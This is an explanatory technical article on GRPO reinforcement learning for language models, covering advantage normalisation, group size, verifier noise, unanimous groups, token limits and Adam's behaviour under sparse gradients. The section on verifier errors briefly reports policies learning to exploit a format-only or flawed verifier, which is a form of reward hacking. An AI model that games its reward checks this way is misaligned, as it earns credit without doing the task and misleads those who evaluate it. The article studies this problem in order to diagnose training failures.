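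Larger batches allow larger steps. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) varied the number of prompts per step from 64 to 1,024, with groups of eight responses. Progress per response was about the same across batch sizes when the learning rate grew with the square root of the batch size. With a fixed learning rate, larger batches made less progress per response.

Such noise can change the outcome of a whole run, as Hou (2026) shows in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*. Hou trained a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with 256 rollouts per step. With only the question as a prompt, the model's pass rate was 0.23%, so the expected number of correct responses was about 0.6 per step, and more than half of the early steps would have contained none. After 80 steps, one run had reached 8.9% accuracy and another, identical except for its random seed,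 had reached 1.3%.

Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the initial pass rate to 18.3%. When Hou used this prompt to compare versions of GRPO, two seeds of the same version ended within two percentage points of each other, at around 50% accuracy. Two seeds per setting are few, but the contrast is large. Early luck also compounds, because a model that happens to learn from its first successes will produce more of them.

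### What dividing by the standard deviation does

Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't make a rare success any more reliable, since it multiplies the signal and the noise from a group by the same factor. It does change how much each problem counts. Dr. GRPO's average update is proportional to ∇p, the true gradient of the pass rate. In a very large group the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so GRPO's average update is

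∇p / √(p(1 − p))

This is also the gradient of 2 arcsin(√p), whose derivative with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). With large groups and right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO therefore performs gradient ascent on the average of 2 arcsin(√p) over the training problems, while Dr. GRPO performs it on the average of p. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) develops this interpretation of changes to the advantages as changes to the objective.

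Both objectives are highest when the model solves every problem every time, but they weight improvements differently. The weight 1/√(p(1 − p)) is 2 at a pass rate of 50%, 4.6 at 5% and 10 at 1%. Raising one problem's pass rate from 1% to 2% therefore adds about as much to GRPO's objective as raising another's from 50% to 54%. The weight is symmetric around 50%, so going from 98% to 99% counts as much as going from 1% to 2%.

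Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, introduced Dr. GRPO partly to remove this weighting, which they call a difficulty bias. The case for removing it is that developers usually care about average accuracy, which rises by the same amount whichever problem improves by one percentage point. The weighting also emphasizes nearly solved problems, where little remains to gain, and amplifies groups whose gradient direction depends on a single response.

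One reason to keep it is statistical. The classical arcsine transformation makes the noise in an observed proportion roughly the same whatever the true proportion is. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) uses this scale to choose training problems, and proves that GRPO's updates are uniform along it.

Ge and colleagues offer a different argument, based on step size. Gradient ascent can safely take longer steps where the objective curves less. They prove that, in a simplified model, the curvature of a problem's pass rate p near the current parameters is at most a constant times the reward's standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by the standard deviation therefore lengthens the step where the objective is flatter. The proof assumes that each problem has exactly one correct response and that the trainer knows the exact gradient, so it leaves out the sampling noise that makes rare successes troublesome.

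Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derive the weight that raises the pass rate p fastest in an idealized model. In this model, a problem with weight w(p) improves at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)w(p), so the time to get from one pass rate to another is proportional to the integral of 1/(p(1 − p)w(p)). Minimizing that time while holding the integral of w fixed gives w = 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is GRPO's weight.

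The best weight depends on which quantity is held fixed. If it is the integral of p(1 − p)w(p) instead, the same calculation gives 1/(p(1 − p)), which favours the extremes even more. Heckel and colleagues also consider the number of rollouts needed to see a success, which grows as 1/p. The best weight is then 1/(p√(1 − p)), which is about 100 at a pass rate of 1%, 2.8 at 50% and 10 at 99%. This favours nearly solved problems about as much as GRPO's weight does, but hard problems far more.

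An even simpler method, sampling until a response is correct and training on that response alone, gives a similar weight. It performs gradient ascent on log p, which weights the gradient of p by 1/p. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) derives this and notes that it isn't clear whether the logarithm has a rigorous justification in reinforcement learning.

### Why small groups weaken the weighting

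The arcsine objective describes very large groups, but many runs use only 8 or 16 rollouts per problem. Bay and Yearick calculate that GRPO's average update reaches 95% of the size it would have in a very large group with 11 rollouts at a pass rate of 50%, 36 at 10% and 69 at 5%.

The shortfall arises because GRPO's update is proportional to the standard deviation found in each group. The function √(x(1 − x)) curves downwards, so random variation in the fraction correct lowers its average, and unanimous groups contribute zero. For moderate pass rates the relative loss is about 1/(8Gp(1 − p)), so keeping it below ε takes roughly

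G = 1/(8ε p(1 − p))

At a pass rate of 5%, this approximation gives 53 rollouts instead of the exact 69 because it understates the effect of unanimous groups. The law is one reason to give hard problems larger groups, but it describes only the average update. Even with 69 rollouts at this pass rate, the noise is half the size of the signal according to the one-parameter formula.

The shortfall is greatest for the problems that the division is supposed to favour. At a small pass rate, nearly all mixed groups contain exactly one success. Such a group occurs with probability about Gp, and its rewards have a standard deviation of √(G − 1)/G, so the average update is about √(G − 1) times ∇p. This weight can't exceed √(G − 1), which is 2.65 for groups of eight, however rare success becomes. The table gives GRPO's weight on ∇p relative to its weight at a pass rate of 50%. Under Dr. GRPO, every entry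 would be 1.

| Pass rate | G = 8 | G = 16 | Very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| 5% | 1.33 | 1.69 | 2.29 |
| 1% | 1.41 | 1.93 | 5.03 |

With groups of eight, GRPO weights progress on a problem with a 1% pass rate only 1.4 times as heavily as progress on one with a 50% pass rate, not five times. Bay and Yearick find the same weakening in a simulation based on real problem difficulties. Problems with pass rates below 10% or above 90% received 17.0% of the total gradient under GRPO with groups of eight and 14.3% under Dr. GRPO. In the large-group limit, the shares for the same problems would be 24.7% and 13.9%.

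That simulation gave each of 6,000 problems its own one-parameter policy, with starting pass rates taken from a language model's record on a large mathematics collection. After 150 steps, GRPO had raised the average pass rate on the hardest quarter of the problems to 0.99, and Dr. GRPO had raised it to 0.88. This result favours dividing by the group's standard deviation, but part of the lead may come from larger steps. The standard deviation is never more than 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles the update, and a higher learning rate could give Dr. GRPO some of the same benefit. The simulated problems also share no parameters, so a bad update on one can't harm another.

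### Comparisons on language models

Most comparisons on language models find that dividing by the standard deviation makes little difference. The original test of Dr. GRPO can't isolate the effect, because Liu, Chen and colleagues removed this division and a division by response length at the same time. Removing both made their 1.5-billion-parameter model's wrong answers much shorter, which they attribute to the change in length weighting.

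In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) varied only the division while training an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Performance was similar whether they divided by the standard deviation of each group, by that of the whole batch, or not at all. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning model, also compares these options and finds no significant difference in accuracy or in the growth of response length. In Hou's experiments, Dr. GRPO beat standard GRPO, but only by 0.3 and 1.8 percentage points, no more than the difference between two seeds.

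Ge and colleagues report the clearest benefit from dividing by each group's standard deviation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on an easy and a hard part of GSM8K. All methods performed alike for the first 100 iterations. By iteration 300, accuracy on the training problems was about 3 percentage points higher with division than without it on the easy part and about 7 points higher on the hard part, but the gap then narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model, division also helped in a single run on a harder training set. It made no clear difference across three seeds when the model could already solve most of the problems.

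Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, trained models of four and eight billion parameters and found that no longer dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards made training more stable on easy problems and changed little on hard ones. They attribute this to nearly all rewards becoming the same on easy data, so that the trainer divides by a very small number and the updates become too large. The standard deviation they removed was calculated over the whole batch, so dividing by it rescales all problems equally and doesn't favour the hard ones. Their result is therefore a reason to watch the size of the updates, but it doesn't count against difficulty weighting as such.

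Dropping the division can also prevent a model from learning the required output format. In *GDPO* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to call software tools, with separate rewards for correctness and formatting. Averaged over five runs, 76% of its outputs had the correct format with the division, and none did without it. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 30.2% with the division and 29.3% without it. Because the task combines two rewards, the result may not apply to mathematics with a single right-or-wrong reward.

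Weighting hard problems more heavily has helped in some runs. Heckel and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles, mainly Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model initially solved about 2.5% of the puzzles. Training with GRPO or a method equivalent to Dr. GRPO raised this to about 74%, while three weightings that favour hard problems more than easy ones raised it to about 80%. A weighting that favoured hard and easy problems equally did no better than GRPO.

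The three successful weightings also penalize the rollouts of all-wrong groups, which GRPO ignores, and part of the gain came from this penalty. When Heckel and colleagues removed it from one of the weightings, performance fell but stayed above GRPO's. They found no meaningful difference between weightings for models that supervised training had already brought to 30% to 40% accuracy.

The experiments suggest that GRPO's division makes little difference for a capable model with small groups, as expected from the table. Emphasis on hard problems matters more when a model initially fails on most of its training set.

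The number of rollouts per problem has also mattered less than one might expect from the group-size law. The learning curves hardly changed when Khatri and colleagues varied it from 8 to 32 while keeping the total batch fixed. Larger groups reduce the shortfall on hard problems, but at a fixed budget they mean fewer problems per step.

### When the verifier accepts a wrong answer

If success is rare, a large share of rewards can go to wrong answers even when the verifier accepts few of them. Suppose the pass rate is 1% and the verifier accepts every right answer and 0.5% of wrong ones. Of 10,000 rollouts, 100 are right and earn a reward, and so do about 50 of the 9,900 wrong ones. About a third of the rewarded rollouts are therefore wrong. With the same verifier and a pass rate of 50%, only about 0.5% of the rewarded rollouts would be wrong.

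The trainer reinforces a wrongly rewarded rollout as strongly as a right one. The harm depends on which wrong answers the verifier accepts. If it accepts them at random, with probability f, and accepts every right answer, the expected reward is

p + (1 − p)f = f + (1 − f)p

The gradient of this is (1 − f)∇p, which points in the same direction as the true gradient and is only 0.5% shorter in the example. The wrongly rewarded responses share no features beyond those of wrong answers in general, so their effects largely cancel over many groups, but they still add noise. If most of the variation in scores is unrelated to correctness, 50% more rewards raise the noise by about a fifth.

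Hou's experiments support this. Hou randomly reversed the verifier's verdict on 10% of rollouts, in both directions. At the initial pass rate of 18.3%, about a third of the rewarded rollouts were then wrong, the same share as in the example. Two runs still achieved 91% and 106% of the improvement that an accurate verifier gave. With 30% of verdicts reversed, two runs kept 61% and 83% of the improvement, measured on a different set of problems and earlier in training.

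These results may not extend to very low pass rates, because GRPO's normalization doesn't exactly cancel the effect of random reversals. Hou argues that it does, since reversals only shift and rescale the expected reward, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the corrupted rewards, which doesn't shrink in proportion to the signal. At a pass rate of 1% with 10% of the verdicts reversed, 10.8% of the rollouts earn a reward, and 92% of those are wrong. Compared with training on correct verdicts, the standard deviation is about three times as large, and GRPO's average update in large groups is only a quarter of the size.

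Systematic verifier errors are more harmful, because the policy can learn to exploit them. In another of Hou's experiments, the verifier checked only the format of responses. The two runs kept 30% and 16% of the improvement, while 97% of responses ended up in the required format. A real verifier that accepts one kind of wrong answer falls between these cases. While successes are rare, that kind of answer may earn rewards more often than correct reasoning, and GRPO will then make it more common.

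The same arithmetic applies in reverse to problems that the model has nearly mastered. If the pass rate is 99% and the verifier rejects 0.5% of right answers, a third of the rollouts it marks wrong are actually right. In a group of eight where the only rollout marked wrong is one of these, a correct solution gets an advantage of −2.65. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), on an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model, describes how small verifier errors and skewed answer distributions could dominate the remaining gradient near saturation and stall learning. The model's developers usually traced such plateaus to prompts that were too easy or practically impossible, or to faults in the data or verifier that made a shortcut easier than real reasoning.

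### Right answers from guessing

A verifier that never makes a mistake can still reward bad reasoning. If a puzzle asks whether a statement is true or false, a model that guesses is right half the time. Its rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest possible for 0/1 rewards, and fewer than 1% of its groups of eight answers are all right or all wrong. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) lists four measures of how much signal a problem offers, including the chance of a mixed group and the number of right–wrong pairs in a group. All four are highest at a pass rate of 50%, so by these measures a problem on which the model only guesses would be ideal for training.

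If the guesses in such a group have nothing to do with the reasoning before them, right and wrong rollouts differ systematically only in the final answer. When the correct answer is "true", the average update therefore makes "true" more likely on this puzzle, which amounts to memorizing the answer. The average update for the reasoning tokens is zero, but any one group still pushes them in a random direction. If most of the puzzles in the training set have the answer "true", the model can also raise its reward by saying "true" more often.

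In practice, a model may reason correctly on some attempts and guess on the rest. If it reasons correctly on 20% of attempts and its guesses are right half the time, its pass rate is 60%, and two-thirds of its right answers are guesses. The average update still favours sound reasoning, because it always leads to the right answer, but the reward separates it from guessing much less clearly than the pass rate suggests.

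Liu, Liu and colleagues removed many true-or-false questions from their training data after finding cases in which a model reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning. They didn't separately measure how much these questions would have harmed training, so the evidence for the size of the effect is weaker than for verifier errors.

Lucky guesses are less of a problem on questions with more possible answers. On knights-and-knaves puzzles with two characters, random labelling alone would produce both successes and failures in about 90% of groups of eight attempts. With eight characters, it would do so in only about 3%. When answers are harder to guess, each success is better evidence of sound reasoning, but a weak model will more often produce groups with only failures.

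## How often training prompts give no gradient

In measurements published in 2026, between a quarter and about four-fifths of the groups that models produced on mathematics problems were unanimous. The share depends mainly on how well the problems suit the model, and it changes as the model learns. It also depends on the wording of the prompt, the limit on response length, and the sampling temperature, which sets how randomly the model chooses tokens.

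### A large problem collection before training

Bay and Yearick estimated the share for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 competition and textbook problems. The collection records how often Meta's Llama-3.1-8B solved each problem in 64 attempts. Bay and Yearick put each solve rate into the formula for the chance of a unanimous group and averaged the results.

| Group size | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
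|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous groups | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

Larger groups help slowly because so many problems lie at the extremes. Llama-3.1-8B solved 7.2% of them on every attempt and 4.0% on none.

However, the 17% for groups of 64 is too high. The 64 recorded attempts at each problem are a group of 64, and only 11.2% of those groups are unanimous (7.2% plus 4.0%). The formula overestimates because it takes each observed solve rate as exact. It assumes that a model that failed a problem 64 times will always fail it, but a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem would fail 64 times in a row more than half the time. For the same reason, some of these 11.2% of problems would give a gradient in a larger group, although Bay and Yearick say they give none at any group size. The error is small for groups of eight, where sampling from the recorded attempts gives 43% instead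 of 44%.

### Rates in training runs

He and colleagues measured the share during training and named it the Advantage Collapse Rate (ACR):

ACR = (number of groups with σ < 10⁻⁶) / (number of groups in the batch)

Here σ is the standard deviation of a group's rewards, and the tiny threshold allows for rounding. With right-or-wrong rewards, the ACR is the share of groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. GRPO already calculates σ, so logging the ACR adds almost no overhead.

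He and colleagues trained six models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family for 500 steps on 500 problems from MATH. In *Momentum for Reasoning*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained one of the same models on the problems from *DAPO*. The share of prompts that gave no gradient was nearly the same with GRPO (24.7%) as with Dr. GRPO (23.9%).

Two other reports give higher figures. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) covers the first 200 steps of training small Qwen3 models on DeepScaleR, another collection of mathematics problems. The *OmniFysics-Nano-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that handles text, images and video. Before reinforcement learning, the developers sampled four responses to each candidate prompt and dropped the prompt if all four earned the same reward. This removed 74% of the mathematical prompts.

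| Source | Model | Problems | Group size | Stage | Unanimous groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5B / 3B / 14B | 500 from MATH | 8 | average over 500 steps | 45% / 37% / 28% |
| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B / 7B | 500 from MATH | 8 | average over 500 steps | 40% / 33% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | DAPO's problems | 8 | during training | 25% |
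| *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* | Qwen3-Base, 0.6B / 4B | DeepScaleR | 8 | first 200 steps | 66% / 51% |
| *OmniFysics-Nano-V2 Technical Report* | OmniFysics-Nano-V2 | its own mathematical prompts | 4 | before reinforcement learning | 74% |

Within each family, the larger models had fewer unanimous groups. This probably reflects how hard the problems were for them, and the trend may not hold for still larger models. In separate runs by He and colleagues, the 7B model had the lowest rate of unanimous groups, at 15%, while the 14B model had 36%. They suggest that a model too strong for its problems produces more groups in which every answer is correct. None of these models has more than 14 billion parameters, so the figures are weak evidence about the largest commercial models.

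### Problems that are too easy or too hard

The formula predicts that unanimous groups are common for very easy and very hard problems and rare in between. He et al. found this pattern when they sorted MATH problems into seven levels by how often Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved them. The ACR was above 45% at the two easiest and two hardest levels, and about 30% for problems with solve rates between 10% and 50%.

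The low point of this U is higher than the formula predicts. He et al. took their 500 training problems from the level where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had a solve rate of 30% to 50%. At those pass rates, between 1% and 6% of groups of eight should be unanimous. When they trained the same model, 40% of groups were unanimous, with 24.8% all wrong and 15.2% all right.

The rise in pass rates during training can explain the groups in which every answer was right, but not the quarter of groups in which every answer was wrong. On many of the problems, the pass rate in training must have been well below the solve rate used to select them. The original solve rates may have come from too few attempts or from different sampling settings. Choosing problems of medium difficulty therefore doesn't guarantee groups with both right and wrong answers, even when the difficulty ratings come from the model being trained.

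### Whether the early rate predicts the final accuracy

He and colleagues also found that the rate early in training predicts how well a run will end. They compared 245 runs, which combined five model sizes, seven difficulty levels and seven group sizes. For each run they took the average ACR over the first 100 steps, ACR₁₀₀, and the final accuracy on MATH-500, a test set of 500 problems. The best-fitting line was

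final accuracy = 51.4 − 29.6 × ACR₁₀₀

with accuracy in percent and ACR₁₀₀ between 0 and 1. Its R² was 0.617, so the line accounts for about 62% of the variation in accuracy between runs.

This doesn't show that unanimous groups caused the low accuracy, because model size and problem difficulty affect both quantities. A small model fails more often, so it produces more all-wrong groups, and it would also score worse on the test even without reinforcement learning. In the main runs, the smallest and largest models had average ACRs of 0.45 and 0.28. At a slope of 29.6, that difference corresponds to 5 percentage points of accuracy, but the models finished 48 points apart, at 24.6% and 72.5%. They were further apart before training, at 6.8% and 68.4%.

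Problem difficulty similarly confounds the comparison. A training set of very easy problems produces many groups in which every answer is correct, but it would probably teach the model little even if every group gave a gradient.

Temperature was not one of the three factors in the 245 runs, so it offers a separate test of the fitted line. When He and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0, the ACR fell from 0.46 to 0.08. Accuracy peaked at temperatures of 0.3 to 0.5, whereas the line predicts a gain of 11 percentage points and the best result at the highest temperature. They conclude that a low ACR is necessary for good performance but not sufficient.

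The results for group size better support the idea that lowering the ACR improves accuracy. Going from two rollouts to eight reduced the ACR from 0.52 to 0.20 and improved accuracy. But larger groups also give each problem more rollouts and a less noisy baseline, which could improve accuracy even if the ACR stayed the same. A fairer test would change only how unanimous groups are treated. AVSPO, a method from He and colleagues, does this by giving those groups nonzero advantages, and it raised accuracy in their experiments.

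The ACR is still a useful warning. If nearly every group in the first 100 steps has identical rewards, most of the computation is wasted, whatever the cause.

### How the mix changes during training

As a problem's pass rate rises from 0 to 1, its groups go from all wrong to mixed to all right. The share of unanimous groups can therefore stay the same while all-right groups replace all-wrong ones, so logging the two kinds separately is useful.

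Groups in which every rollout is correct can quickly become the majority. *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the 12,000 MATH training problems, with eight rollouts per problem. The share of all-correct groups rose from near zero to more than 50% within 50 steps and then settled at about 75%. At step 250, about 5% of groups were all wrong. That left only a fifth of the training set, roughly 2,400 problems, giving a gradient at any one time.

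A small gain in accuracy can stop many problems from giving a gradient. Xu and colleagues also tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a subset of MATH-500 before and after a further round of reinforcement learning. Average accuracy rose by 2.3%, while the share of problems it solved on all eight attempts rose from 81.5% to 88.5%.

Chen and colleagues also saw the share of unanimous groups rise over training, and in Bay and Yearick's simulation it rose towards 100%. In *DAPO*'s training log, the share of prompts with only right answers rises and then levels off below 100%. Bay and Yearick reproduce that curve's shape by assuming that problems gradually become easy for the model. This only weakly supports their account, because a generic levelling-off curve fits the same points slightly better.

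All-wrong groups are more persistent. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) reports five GRPO runs that started from the same saved checkpoint of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. That checkpoint had failed on 696 of the training problems. In an average run, the model solved about 15% of these for the first time during further training and did not solve the rest.

Which prompts give no gradient depends partly on luck. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model five times on 1,023 MATH problems, 292 of which had an estimated pass rate of 10% or less. Of these hard problems, 218 earned no reward in at least one run, but only 64 earned none in all five. With 128 fresh attempts per problem, the model solved 116 of the 218 at least once.

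In the same runs, performance on hard problems improved, but slowly. On a set of problems that an earlier study had labelled unlearnable, the average reward rose by 0.042 per 100 training steps, compared with 0.112 on problems labelled learnable and 0.380 on easy ones.

A list of hard problems based on a few rollouts is uncertain. Chakma and colleagues measured the agreement between two such lists by dividing the number of problems on both by the number on at least one. With 8 to 16 rollouts per problem, the agreement was 0.63 to 0.73, and they project that reaching 0.90 would take 242 rollouts per problem. Sampling the same model twice produced most of the disagreement they found between separately trained models.

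### The effect of the prompt

A model can fail every attempt at a problem because the prompt doesn't get it to write the right kind of response. Hou tested a model on GSM8K with a prompt that described the required format, with tags around the reasoning and the answer, but gave no examples. The model produced the right tags in 62.6% of its responses, but the text inside often repeated the question or contained fragments of web-page code, and accuracy was 0.08%. When the prompt included three worked examples, 94.2% of responses had the right format and accuracy was 18.3%.

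At a pass rate of 0.08%, 99.4% of groups of eight would contain only wrong answers. Hou calculates that a run of 200 steps would sample 6,400 groups, of which about 40 would be mixed, with both right and wrong answers. By the same formula, 80% of groups would be mixed at a pass rate of 18.3%. The model and the questions are the same at both pass rates, so the prompt caused almost all of the missing gradient.

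Both shares are approximate. An accuracy of 0.08% on 1,319 test questions is a single correct answer, so the true pass rate could easily be several times higher or lower, though mixed groups would be rare either way. The 80% is too high because Hou's calculation uses the average pass rate. In Hou's training logs, 72% of first-step rollouts belonged to mixed groups in one run and 44% in the other. These shares average 58%, but they vary a lot by chance because each step has only 32 groups. By the last step, the share had fallen to 56% in the first run and risen to 66% in the second.

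The pass rate also depends on the sampling method. Before training, the model with the three-example prompt solved 42.3% of Hou's validation questions when it always chose the most likely token, but only 21.4% when it sampled at a temperature of 1.0. The first method doesn't work for training because all eight rollouts in each group would be identical and get the same reward. A pass rate from a published benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to how many mixed groups a model will produce in training.

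### The effect of token limits

Trainers cap the length of each response, and a rollout that reaches the cap before giving its answer earns a reward of 0, even if its reasoning was correct up to that point. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) notes that models without prior instruction training often fail to stop when they should and reach the cap, especially early in reinforcement learning.

If a fraction c of otherwise correct solutions exceed the length cap, the pass rate falls from p to p(1 − c). For example, if a model would solve a problem 30% of the time but half of its correct solutions are too long, the pass rate drops to 15%. The chance that all eight solutions in a group are wrong then rises from 6% to 27%.

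On easy problems, truncation has the opposite effect. If a model always reasons correctly but 10% of its responses are too long, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one failure. These mixed groups give a gradient, but their right and wrong rollouts differ only in length. The update teaches the model to write shorter solutions and nothing about the mathematics, so a low share of unanimous groups does not always mean that the model is learning to reason better.

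Chakma and colleagues tested how much the limit matters by raising it from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens and sampling 128 new responses to each of their 1,023 problems. The share of truncated responses fell from 9.6% to 3.2%, but the list of hard problems barely changed. Agreement between the lists from the two limits was 0.90, compared with 0.88 between two separate evaluations at the same limit. Most hard problems were therefore hard for this model for reasons other than response length.

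The result may not carry over to models that write much longer solutions, and Chakma and colleagues changed the token limit only when evaluating the model. The figures for Qwen2.5-Math-7B are consistent with a larger effect. A study by He and colleagues capped its responses at 1,024 tokens and found 33% of groups unanimous, while Chen and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens and found 25%. The two studies also used different training problems, so the limit may explain only part of the gap, or none of it.

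## How missing and noisy gradients destabilise training

A missing gradient on one problem does little harm by itself, because the model simply learns nothing from that problem. Missing gradients can destabilise training because each step combines many problems and the optimizer carries information from one step to the next. Some of the effects are better supported than others. Missing gradients certainly reduce the effective batch size, and several training logs show models' outputs becoming less varied. The idea that a period with little or no gradient makes the optimizer take oversized steps rests mostly on simulations and experiments with video games.

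### Fewer useful problems in each batch

Suppose a batch has N prompts, M of them produce mixed groups, and the trainer averages the loss over all N. Let each mixed group contribute a gradient with mean μ and independent noise of standard deviation s, while the other groups contribute zero. Then

mean gradient = Mμ/N

noise = √M s/N

signal-to-noise ratio = √M μ/s

The ratio here is the mean divided by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the ratio in *SPEED-RL*. The table compares batches of 512 prompts with an ideal batch in which all 512 groups are mixed.

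| Unanimous groups | Mixed groups | Mean gradient | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 384 | 75% | 87% |
| 60% | 205 | 40% | 63% |
| 80% | 102 | 20% | 45% |

If 60% of groups are unanimous, only about 205 of 512 sampled prompts contribute to the policy gradient. Dividing the loss by 205 instead of 512 would restore the size of the mean gradient, but it would increase the noise by the same factor. Restoring the signal-to-noise ratio would require sampling about 1,280 prompts, so that about 512 contribute.

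A single update can contain far fewer useful groups than the batch size suggests. *DAPO* sampled 16 responses to each of 512 prompts, then split these 8,192 responses into 16 updates of 512 responses, the equivalent of 32 groups each. If 60% of groups were unanimous, only about 13 of the 32 would be mixed. *DAPO* reports that the share of all-right groups grew during training, and warns that this weakens the gradient and makes it noisier.

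The size of the gradient also varies between updates because M, the number of non-unanimous groups in the batch, varies. Li, Liu and Yang (2025), in *Adaptive Group Policy Optimization*, removed this variation by leaving unanimous groups out of the loss average, which amounts to dividing by M. They trained on 32 prompts per step, split into mini-batches of eight. If each group independently has a 60% chance of being unanimous, M averages 3.2 in a batch of eight, with a standard deviation of 1.4, so the correction is often large.

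The mask's benefit was small. On MATH-500, Li and colleagues' full method scored 74.6% with a seven-billion-parameter model and 77.2% with a 14-billion-parameter one, compared with 73.4% and 75.0% without the mask. The differences are six and eleven problems, and they chose each run's best checkpoint by its score on the same test.

### What Adam restores and what it doesn't

Most trainers don't apply the gradient directly. They use Adam, an optimizer that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed to adjust the step for each parameter separately. It keeps two running averages, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

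m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

The parameter then moves by η m/√v, where η is the learning rate. The full method adds a tiny constant to the denominator and corrects both averages for starting at zero. The usual defaults are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, so m reflects roughly the last ten gradients and v roughly the last thousand.

If every gradient shrinks to 40% of its former size, m and √v both end up at 40% and the step is unchanged. Kingma and Ba present this as an advantage, and it means that a lasting rise in unanimous groups doesn't shrink the steps in proportion. The signal-to-noise ratio is a different matter. When noise dominates a parameter's gradient, the systematic part of each step is about η times that parameter's signal-to-noise ratio. The random part has a typical size of

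η √((1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)) ≈ 0.23η

In the example with 205 mixed groups, the systematic part falls by 37% while the random part stays at 0.23η. Under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which multiplies the raw gradient by a fixed learning rate, the systematic part would fall by 60% and the random part by 37%. Adam thus keeps the model moving at nearly its old speed, but a larger share of the movement is in random directions.

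Clipping and the KL penalty don't fix the gradient noise caused by rare successes. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out that these methods can reduce how much a rare success contributes, but can't supply more successes to average over.

*Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a measurement that suggests how noisy these gradients are. In supervised training, the new gradient pointed in almost the same direction as Adam's running average, with a cosine similarity of 0.997. In reinforcement learning the similarity was −0.007, so the two were essentially unrelated. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute this to the training data changing as the policy changes, but sampling noise alone would produce the same result, and the measurement can't separate the two effects.

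They also found that reinforcement learning works without Adam's rescaling. Across three models and two limits on response length, SGD matched or beat AdamW, a variant of Adam, on average mathematics scores in five of six comparisons. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 70.0% with SGD and 69.5% with AdamW at the longer limit. SGD needed a much larger learning rate, and the main runs lasted only 270 steps. Still, the result makes it less likely that Adam's handling of weak batches determines whether a run succeeds.

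### Adam after a quiet spell

Adam can also take steps that are too large. Imagine that a parameter's gradient has been zero for so long that m and v have both decayed to zero. A single new gradient g then gives m = (1 − β₁)g and v = (1 − β₂)g², so the step is

η (1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂) = η × 0.1/√0.001 ≈ 3.2η

A steady gradient would give a step of η. Kingma and Ba derived this limit and noted that it applies only in the most extreme case, when every earlier gradient was zero.

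*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) notes that Adam keeps updating the parameters between nonzero gradients because its momentum, m, fades gradually. If only zeros follow an isolated gradient, each later step is about a tenth smaller than the one before, and the total movement, including the first step, is about 32η. If large gradients follow instead, the steps grow before they shrink. In a simulation in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), 100,000 nearly zero gradients were followed by a run of constant large ones, and the step size peaked at 6.6η on the twelfth large gradient.

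These numbers depend heavily on β₂. The same paper lists β₂ = 0.95 for several large model families, including Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen2.5, while PyTorch defaults to 0.999.

| After a very long silence | β₂ = 0.999 | β₂ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 3.2η | 0.45η |
| Largest step if the gradient then stays constant | 6.6η | 1.1η |
| Total movement from one isolated gradient | 32η | 5.8η |

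The problem almost disappears at β₂ = 0.95, and even at 0.999 it requires a very long run of zero gradients. Suppose that gradients of a steady size stop for 100 steps and then one of the same size arrives. By then v has lost only a tenth of its value, so the first step is about 0.1η. The gap would have to last about 4,700 steps for that first step to reach η. A gap at the very start of a run is somewhat riskier, but Adam's bias correction helps. A first gradient after 100 steps without one gives a step of about η, and after 1,000 it gives 2.5η.

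A batch gives no gradient when every group in it is unanimous. If each group is unanimous with probability u, this happens to a batch of N groups with probability u^N. At a pass rate of 1% and a group size of eight, u is 0.92, so a batch of eight prompts gives no gradient 53% of the time, a batch of 32 prompts 8% of the time, and a batch of 512 almost never. In Hou's run, which had a pass rate of 0.23%, more than half of the early steps would have had no gradient, but ten such steps in a row would still be rare. A run would go a thousand steps without a gradient only if its batches were small and the model almost never succeeded.

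A sharp rise in the gradient can have a similar effect even if the gradient was never zero. In *Adam on Local Time*, Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024) analysed a gradient that stays constant for a long time and then becomes k times larger. With Adam's default settings, the first step after the change is 1.8η for k = 10 and 3.3η for k = 100. This could happen in a run where the only gradient before the first successes is a small one from the KL term.

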